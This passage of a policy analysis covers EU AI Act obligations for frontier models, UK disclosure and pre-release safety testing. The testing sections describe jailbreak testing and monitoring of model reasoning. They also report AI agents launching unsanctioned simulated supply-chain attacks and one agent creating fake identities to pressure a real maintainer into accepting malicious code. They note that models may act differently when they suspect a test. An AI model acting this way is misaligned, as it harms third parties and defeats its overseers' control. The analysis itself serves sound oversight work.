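Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 54 gives foreign providers until release to appoint an EU representative, but the notification can fall due earlier, so a foreign developer may have to notify the Commission before it has a representative. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it expected providers to have appointed a representative and checked both the general-purpose and the systemic-risk criteria, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers.

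Suppose that a firm in Berlin downloads a Chinese open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, fine-tunes it with 5 × 10²² FLOP and sells it as a customer-service tool. The Chinese developer placed the model on the market by uploading it to a public site for download in the EU, so the developer is the provider and must notify the Commission. The site that hosts the files is not the provider, and the Berlin firm is responsible only for its product.

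If a Chinese developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use of its model in the EU, and a Berlin firm builds that model into a product for the EU, the European Commission treats the Berlin firm as the model's provider. The firm would then have to notify the Commission and meet all the duties that follow. Because it did not train the model, it would struggle to describe the training data or explain a compute estimate, so it needs to check the licence for such an exclusion before it starts building.

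### What the open-source exemption leaves in place

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Model A's developer would have to notify the Commission even if it published the weights under the most permissive licence. Providers that qualify for the exemption need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because open weights reveal little about the data used to train the model.

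Many licences that developers call "open" don't qualify. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. Charging businesses for a model counts as making money from it, even if academics can use it for free. A licence may include proportionate, non-discriminatory restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

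### Models released before August 2025

Older models have until August 2027 to comply, so a few months' difference in release date can change a provider's deadline by about two years. The provider of a model released in May 2025 gets the extra time. If the developer had already trained the model but planned to release it in September 2025, the Commission expected a notification by 16 August 2025.

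Later versions from the same pre-training run also get the extra time to comply, so companies have an incentive, at least until 2027, to keep improving an old base model instead of training a new one. The European Commission defends its broad definition of a model as a way to provide legal certainty, since nobody has yet found a good way to distinguish a minor update from a new model. Providers of older models also don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any use of this exception.

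### How many models are above the line

Only the Commission knows how many notifications it has received. The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. It identified 33 models trained with an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more, from about a dozen developers, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Most of the developers are American, but they also include ByteDance, Huawei and France's Mistral. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the current number is certainly higher. Nearly all 33 models came out before August 2025, so their providers may still have until 2027 to comply.

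Forecasts point to a steep rise in the number of large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts, with 90% confidence, between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its range for 2027 is 10 to 80, depending on how much companies invest and how many can afford the largest training runs. The Commission once associated models this large with a handful of companies, but there could soon be more of them than the AI Office can examine closely.

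*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. Of the models for which Epoch AI gave a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Model A and GPT-4.5 would fall below the new threshold. The Act contains no formula or schedule for changing the threshold.

Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest model at the time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that a threshold at one tenth of the largest model's compute would capture a roughly stable number of models, about 15 a year. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold based on it would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Model A would only just qualify. However, a developer would need to know its rivals' compute to work out its own duties, and companies often keep that figure secret.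 The Commission could publish an updated threshold every year, which would keep most of the benefit and give developers a definite figure to plan around.

### Whether compute is the right measure

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and has left open the possibility of using benchmarks later. It chose compute partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also defends compute thresholds as an objective measure, but concedes that any fixed figure goes out of date.

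The more serious criticism is that the threshold ignores compute used after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer on each one, but this extra compute doesn't count towards the 10²⁵ threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes a duty based on this kind of compute. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs.

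The Commission's counting rules deal with some of these cases. A developer that starts from existing weights or merges them into a new model must count the compute used to produce them, so reusing or expanding a model lowers the total less than it first appears. But a small model that has been fine-tuned well still has a small total, and the total doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions. In these cases the Commission has to rely on designation, which requires it to notice the model first.

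The figures are also hard for outsiders to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing regimes rely on developers' self-reported numbers. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates its compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch AI's own tests. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. An outsider relying on such estimates could accuse a compliant company of failing to notify, or overlook one that should have notified. The AI Office can request the underlying records, but it first needs a reason to doubt the estimate.

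## What developers must disclose and to whom

In the EU, most providers of general-purpose models must keep a file for the AI Office that includes the records behind any compute estimate. Firms that build products on a model have a right to some of that information, and the public has a right to less. In the UK, developers decide what to disclose and to whom.

### What the AI Office receives

The technical documentation for the AI Office describes how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current wording of the documentation duty. Annex XI to the Act sets the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*). *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists training compute, training time and energy consumption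 among them.

The provider does not have to send this file to anyone until the AI Office asks for it. The Code's template, the EU AI Office's *Model Documentation Form*, marks who may receive each item. National authorities must request items through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of its request. Mätzler reports that the first formal requests, in August 2026, included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

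If a model carries systemic risk and its provider follows the Code, the provider also sends the AI Office two documents without waiting for a request. One is a Safety and Security Framework, which describes the company's general method for handling risk, and the other is a Model Report, which covers one model. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) specifies the contents of both.

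In the Framework, the provider defines tiers of risk and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. One tier might begin where a model could guide someone with a biology degree through making a dangerous virus. The provider also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, states whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions, and sets out who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers companies a detailed checklist for allocating responsibility, which suggests that this requirement is hard to interpret.

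Suppose the developer of Model A notifies the Commission on 15 March and plans to release the model on 1 September. The developer must approve its Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, so its deadline is 12 April. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval. After release, the developer must review the Framework at least once a year and record in the review any failure to follow it. The duty to send documents covers the Framework and its updates but does not explicitly cover the review, so the AI Office may have to ask for it.

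The Model Report is much more detailed. In it, the developer describes the model, its training and its intended behaviour, and includes the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user types anything). The developer justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It gives the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, which makes it harder to show only favourable examples. It also attaches any available reports from external evaluators, or explains why it did not need an external evaluator, and outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

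The AI Office must have access to this report by the time the model reaches the market. That can be the day of release, so the Office may have no chance to read it before customers start using the model. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the Code also allows a delay of up to 15 business days, which for Model A would run to 22 September. In the meantime the developer must supply an interim report with its justification for release and any changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. The interim report does not have to contain the full test results, so for three weeks the Office may have the developer's argument without most of the evidence. The extra time is only for writing up the full risk assessment, which the developer must still finish before release, but the Office can't easily check that it did so until the report arrives.

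The developer must update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as an incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must finish the update before releasing any change that would have this effect. For its most capable models, it must also send the Office an updated report every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged or one of a few other exceptions applies.

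Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the judgement calls behind safety claims, to make them visible. The AI Office can already see some of these, because providers that follow the Code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them on request. However, the Office has to know which decisions to ask about, and a taxonomy would help.

### What firms that build on the model receive

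A firm that wants to build a model into its own product gets a description of the model directly from the provider. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, licence, architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Under the Code, the provider supplies this description without being asked and has 14 days to answer requests for more information, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

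A company in Lyon that is building a recruitment tool on Model A, for example, will learn how long a CV the model can read and roughly where the training data came from. Annex XII does not mention safety test results, and the company has no right to the Model Report. But Article 53 entitles it to enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, so it has a decent argument for asking whether the model rates applicants with foreign names lower. The provider might reply that its test data is a trade secret, which the Act protects. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for firms in this position. An employer that only buys the finished tool has no right under Article 53 to documents from Model A's provider.

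### What the public receives

All providers, including open-source providers, must publish a summary of the content used to train their models. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office. Article 53 doesn't require providers to publish their copyright policies.

The Code also requires companies to publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. In practice the company is the first to judge what is necessary. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, though the summary of a Model Report must still describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The company need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, an earlier reference model, so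 the public may learn nothing about some new models.

### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is an event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm or major disruption. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay. The Code turns this into fixed deadlines, which run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved:

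| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must report even if there is only a reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the deadlines as depending on severity, but a death has a longer deadline than a theft of model weights. The order makes more sense if the deadlines depend on how quickly the damage could spread while the authorities wait for a report.

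The provider sends its serious incident report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Code's incident rules do not require it to tell the public or the people harmed. The provider does not have to file a separate report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, but it may have to review its Framework or update its Model Report as a result.

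Suppose the developer of Model A discovers on Monday 7 December 2026 that someone has copied the model's weights. It has until Saturday 12 December to file an initial report. Weekends count because the Code uses "days" here and "business days" elsewhere, so a careful developer would file on Friday. The report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the developer doesn't yet know who took the weights, it can record that as unknown.

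If the developer files on a Friday and the theft is still unresolved four weeks later, it must file an update by 8 January. If it resolves the incident on 1 February, it must file a final report with a root cause analysis by 2 April. If the incident had instead seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the initial report would have been due on Wednesday.

It is open to argument when the five-day reporting period starts. A developer might find an intruder on its network on Monday but learn only on Wednesday that the intruder reached the weights. The developer could say that the period began on Wednesday, but the AI Office might reply that the developer had good reason to suspect the theft on Monday. A theft of payroll records alone would fall outside these rules, because no model was involved.

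What counts as a serious incident is also somewhat unclear. According to Latham & Watkins, the Code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report of the July break-in at Hugging Face but may not require reports of future incidents.

### Disclosure in the UK

No UK statute requires a frontier developer to disclose anything about a model as such. If the thief in the example also took personal data, data-protection law could require a report, but only about the data. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the British system.

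Disclosure rests mainly on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the first 16 companies to sign, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme, the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

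The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They agreed to share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines a home government as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. None of the first 16 companies has its headquarters in the UK, so the British government helped to secure a promise of fuller disclosure that mostly benefits other governments. Companies can choose whether to treat AISI as a trusted actor.

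Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories. Mistral AI later signed the EU Code, under which it would have to give the AI Office a Framework for any model with systemic risk.

### How well companies disclose

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the frameworks themselves. It scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would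 have scored 54%.

The study's criteria are deliberately more demanding than the Seoul promises, so these figures do not mean that companies kept 18% of those promises. The study also measured what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. SaferAI, which produced the study, helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. In Seoul, the companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

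Some results also show how demanding the Code is. A provider can satisfy its rules on responsibility by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or products. The companies' median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

Developers also revise their frameworks after publication. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions and checked whether the company's own account of each revision would tell readers what had changed. Where accounts existed, they omitted 30% of the material changes and identified another 34% only vaguely. For example, Google DeepMind removed "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

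Companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments in their frameworks, and 75% of these changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies also added 173 new commitments. They gave no clear announcement for 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Claude models did much of the coding of these changes, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Other models that coded a sample found a similar pattern.

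The Code calls for a changelog explaining "how and why" a Framework has changed, which a company could arguably satisfy with a vague sentence. The AI Office receives every version and can compare them, but the public can't always. Anthropic, for example, withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework from its website.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the average company's transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens after release. Part of the fall may come from a change in the test, because the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The index also assessed some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI.

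*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models and gave some of the same companies better results. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic disclosed about 80% of the information sought, while most providers fell below 60%. Stelling and colleagues had given xAI's framework 16%, but a company can describe its existing models fairly well and still promise little about how it will handle dangerous ones. The *Atlas* also used Annex IV of the AI Act as its legal standard, which covers high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

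Signing the Code has made little visible difference so far. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of 39 models, gave signatories' models an average transparency score of 27.6, compared with 26.3 for the others. Signatories disclosed less about training data, and they scored 5.6% on compute and energy, compared with 16.7% for non-signatories. This is probably because more of the non-signatories release open-weight models, which need public documentation to be useful. The comparison covers only what companies publish, so signatories may have told the AI Office much more.

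No study appears to have scored companies against the final Code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matched company documents to the measures in a draft of the Code, but explicitly did not judge compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight companies' policies with the Code's measures. Only the AI Office can obtain the unredacted documents needed for a full comparison.

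### A full report for the regulator and a redacted one for the public

Suppose Model A's developer gives the AI Office a complete 200-page Model Report and publishes a 12-page version. The public version reduces the biology and hacking results to a short statement that the model has some dangerous abilities and that safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The developer has probably complied with the Code, which allows these cuts if they protect safeguards or commercial secrets.

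This arrangement benefits the AI Office, which can question the evidence and ask for more samples, and the developer, whose rivals don't learn its methods. It also benefits the public in one respect, because publishing a full account of which attacks get past the model's filters would help attackers.

It is much less useful to the company in Lyon, which has to decide whether to build on the model, or to researchers who want to check the tests. The British government may have only the same 12 pages, unless the developer chooses to share more with AISI. The AI Office is also worse off, because its small evaluation unit could miss a badly designed test that outside scientists might notice. If the Office accepts a weak report, hardly anyone else can object.

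Much of what heavy redaction removes would be safe to publish. An attacker gains little from knowing who tested the model, how many attempts the testers allowed it or what result would have stopped the release, but an outsider needs these facts to judge whether the tests were serious. Where the details are dangerous, an independent auditor could read the full report and tell the public whether it supports the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of this kind, with secure access to non-public information. The public would have to trust the auditor, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could choose one without enough expertise or independence.

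## How a frontier model is stress-tested before release

A Model Report is only as informative as the tests behind it. Pre-deployment testing looks for dangerous abilities, bad conduct and weak safeguards, and each needs its own kind of test. To measure ability, testers switch off whatever would make the model refuse, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. To test conduct, they give the model a legitimate job and an opportunity to misbehave, and watch what it does. To test safeguards, they try to get harmful help from the version customers will use.

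A good result on one kind of test is only weak evidence that a model will do well on the others. For example, a model could be highly skilled at hacking and never attack a system unless asked, yet help anyone who words a request for an attack cleverly enough.

### From a harm to a set of tasks

Testers start by choosing a harm, usually biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, or large-scale manipulation of people. They then work out what someone would have to do to cause the harm, and which of those steps a model could help with or carry out. They cannot let a model try to release a pathogen, so they use substitute tasks, and much of the disagreement about a result is over how closely those tasks match the real ones.

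Cyberattacks are the easiest of these harms to test, because testers can build a target, let the model attack it and then wipe it. AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI sets the easiest tasks at the level of a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, while the hardest usually require deep expertise.

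OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average, but it finished only 2 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to get through. The number of steps explains part of the gap. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, with no second tries, would complete all 32 in 0.95³² ≈ 19% of attempts.

AISI first tested models on public security puzzles, then moved to whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and rarely included the monitoring a real defender would have.

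Loss of control is harder to turn into test tasks because nobody has seen a full example. Testers can check whether a model has the abilities it would need to operate without its developer, such as obtaining computing power. They can also check its conduct, such as whether it stays within the limits of a job. To test for manipulation, they can have people talk to the model and measure whether their opinions change more than those of a comparison group.

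### How much a model helps people in a laboratory

In biology, the main worry is usually that a model will let a person do something they couldn't do before. Testers call this added ability uplift, and measuring it requires comparing two groups of people, one with the model and one without.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of recreating a virus. The trial ran from June to August 2025. One group could use language models, while the control group had only the internet. About four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the control group (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group and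 55.3% of the control group succeeded, but even that difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.059).

When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist, and weak evidence against a moderate benefit. We can't conclude much from it about the far stronger models of late 2026.

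Test results also depend heavily on the choice of task. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts with a language model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, where people contaminate samples and misjudge quantities. A tester who measured only the plans would have been far more alarmed than one who measured only the laboratory work.

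### What testers get access to

Once the tasks are ready, the testers need access to the model, and what they can learn depends on how much access the developer gives them.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the safeguards hold against a determined user | Whether a model that refuses could have done the task |
| Version without refusals or filters | The underlying ability | How the product behaves with its safeguards on |
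| View of the model's reasoning | Whether a failure came from inability, a broken tool or a choice | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
| Weights | How cheaply someone could train the safeguards away, and what happens inside the model | Filters and monitoring that the developer runs outside the model |

Testing a model "without safeguards" can mean removing its training to refuse some requests, or turning off its classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. A developer can turn a classifier off, but the trained refusals are part of the model, and removing them may take further training. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers had the cyber classifiers turned off to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

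Besides helping to catch misconduct, the reasoning can help testers understand why a model failed. If a model stops attacking a network after two hours, its reasoning may show that it had found the right weakness but a tool crashed. The testers can then fix the tool and try again instead of recording that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a separate AISI evaluation of how well an observer can monitor the model, which would be hard to assess without some view of its reasoning.

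Anyone can test an open-weight model once its weights are published, but by then it is often too late to influence the decision to release it. AISI planned to test the Chinese model Kimi K3 after its developer had published the weights, when it could still use the results to warn defenders. Outside testers who want to start earlier need the developer's cooperation, as they do with a closed model.

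### Getting the model's best performance

The result of a capability test depends on the testers' skill as well as the model's. Getting a model to show its full ability, called elicitation, includes giving it suitable tools, clear instructions, and enough time and tokens. A capable model can look harmless if testers give it too few tokens.

AISI's forecasts show how much the token budget can matter. AISI tracks the length of cyber task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models soon exceeded that trend too. The February estimate limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's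 hardest network in November, its median run used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but under the old limit every attempt on that network would probably have failed.

Testers don't tune their methods equally well for every model. The Decoder reports that AISI has acknowledged its tests may slightly understate the capabilities of open-weight models because it had not tuned the models for the tests. A country comparing a closed American model with an open Chinese one should therefore be somewhat wary of a narrow gap between their results.

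### Testing conduct

The results of conduct tests depend heavily on the scenario. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on one test and worse on another.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, asking it to complete a cyber evaluation in a world that other language models simulated, so no action touched a real system. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model attacked the software supply chain in 29.2% of these simulations, for example by pushing malicious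 code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI designed its test around the July break-in at Hugging Face, while AISI's scenarios gave the model other ways to overstep. A developer that has just had an embarrassing failure will probably work hardest on preventing a repeat. AISI's result came out 25 days after the launch announcement, and a customer who read only the announcement would have thought the problem largely solved.

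The 29.2% rate in the simulation may not match how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real projects. It could be too high, because a model might take a simulated world less seriously than a real one, or too low, because a model might behave better when the setting looks like a test. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rate, since AISI put them through the same kind of evaluation.

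Tests meant to measure ability can also reveal bad conduct. In a routine AISI cyber test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, which was then its standard practice. It has since tightened the security of its tests, which makes them safer but slightly less representative of how people use agents.

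Some tests of a model's conduct now take place well before release. OpenAI describes an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra's conduct that could block the model's use even inside the company, an obvious precaution after the Hugging Face incident.

### Attacking the safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to give help it should refuse. To test safeguards, a developer collects known jailbreaks, searches for new ones with automated tools and hires outsiders to find more. It then fixes the weaknesses these attacks reveal and reruns the old attacks on later versions, in case a change has made one work again.

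On its own set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time.

Attempts aren't really independent, though. The 8.5% average could come from many attacks that each work occasionally or from one that works every time, and that difference matters most to an attacker. A single reliable attack would be worse, because whoever found it could publish it. OpenAI specifically searches for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on almost all harmful requests. It also refuses more requests from accounts it considers high-risk and monitors across conversations for patterns that a single message would not reveal. A test that sends isolated prompts to the model does not measure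 these last two safeguards.

### AISI's hardest simulated company network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes an ability test in which two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network, in every run they completed.

The Zero Energy range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones contained a weak route that AISI had planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had no such route because its purpose, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to make models discover their own way in.

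Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest account of the set-up. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for controlling accounts. Its defences included single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, automated protection on individual machines and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. It had to take control of the research section's Windows machines by recovering an encoded form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it only this goal. The models had no internet access or human help, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

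| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time per success | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost per success | $168 | $429 | – |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. News reports often led with that run, but it was much faster than a typical one. Some also compared the five hours the model took to break into the range with the five months AISI spent building it, which are different tasks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the fair comparison would be with human attackers, and AISI has not published one.

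How the models succeeded may matter more than the number of successes. They formed hypotheses about the network's software, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges.

Several features made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models appear to be already inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines they were meant to break into first. AISI describes this as starting with an assumed foothold. It plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

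Other features probably made Zero Energy harder. It was small, had no employees to trick and had none of the forgotten old machines that attackers often use to get into real companies. It also had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on, so the result is a poor guide to attacks on cloud services. The result does suggest that both models can, without help, work through a competently secured internal network once they have a foothold and nobody is looking for them. That is much more than AISI had seen from any model in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to finish The Last Ones.

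*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model and published its system card on 17 November. GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy very probably came after its release, because AISI built its harder ranges after April. Five months of work would have ended in September at the earliest, and customers began getting the model on 3 September. The public learned of both results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

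### Judging a result against a threshold

To decide from a success rate whether to release a model, a developer needs a threshold, preferably one it chose before seeing the results. OpenAI puts a model at its highest cyber level, "Critical", if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack, from start to finish, on a hardened target when given only the general goal.

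Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second condition, and AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Another external evaluator, Irregular, reached a less alarming conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded in all of Irregular's network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The model was also hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection (52% against 51%).

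The disagreement may be about what "hardened" means, because OpenAI's threshold does not list the defences a hardened system must have. Someone could argue that GPT-6 Astra was not Critical because a network with a faulty router and a disabled password protection was not fully hardened. The counterargument is that real companies also have misconfigured routers. I would give this more weight if the mistake had been incidental to the attacks, but the models' starting position depended on it, so the dispute is reasonable.

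Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it prepared safeguards. Under this approach, a model counts as dangerous until tests show otherwise. This is sensible because tests that find no danger are weak evidence of safety, but a developer that applied the rule strictly would treat almost every new model as dangerous.

The last step is a report. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections on jailbreaks, conduct and dangerous abilities, and includes external evaluations by AISI and the nonprofit Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of its biological and cyber evaluations by the threshold they relate to, which makes it easier to see which evidence supports each rating and whether a rating rests on only one or two tests.

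### What repeated runs can prove

Models behave differently from run to run, so testers repeat each task. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding in a single run, and the runs are independent, then

chance of no success in *n* runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

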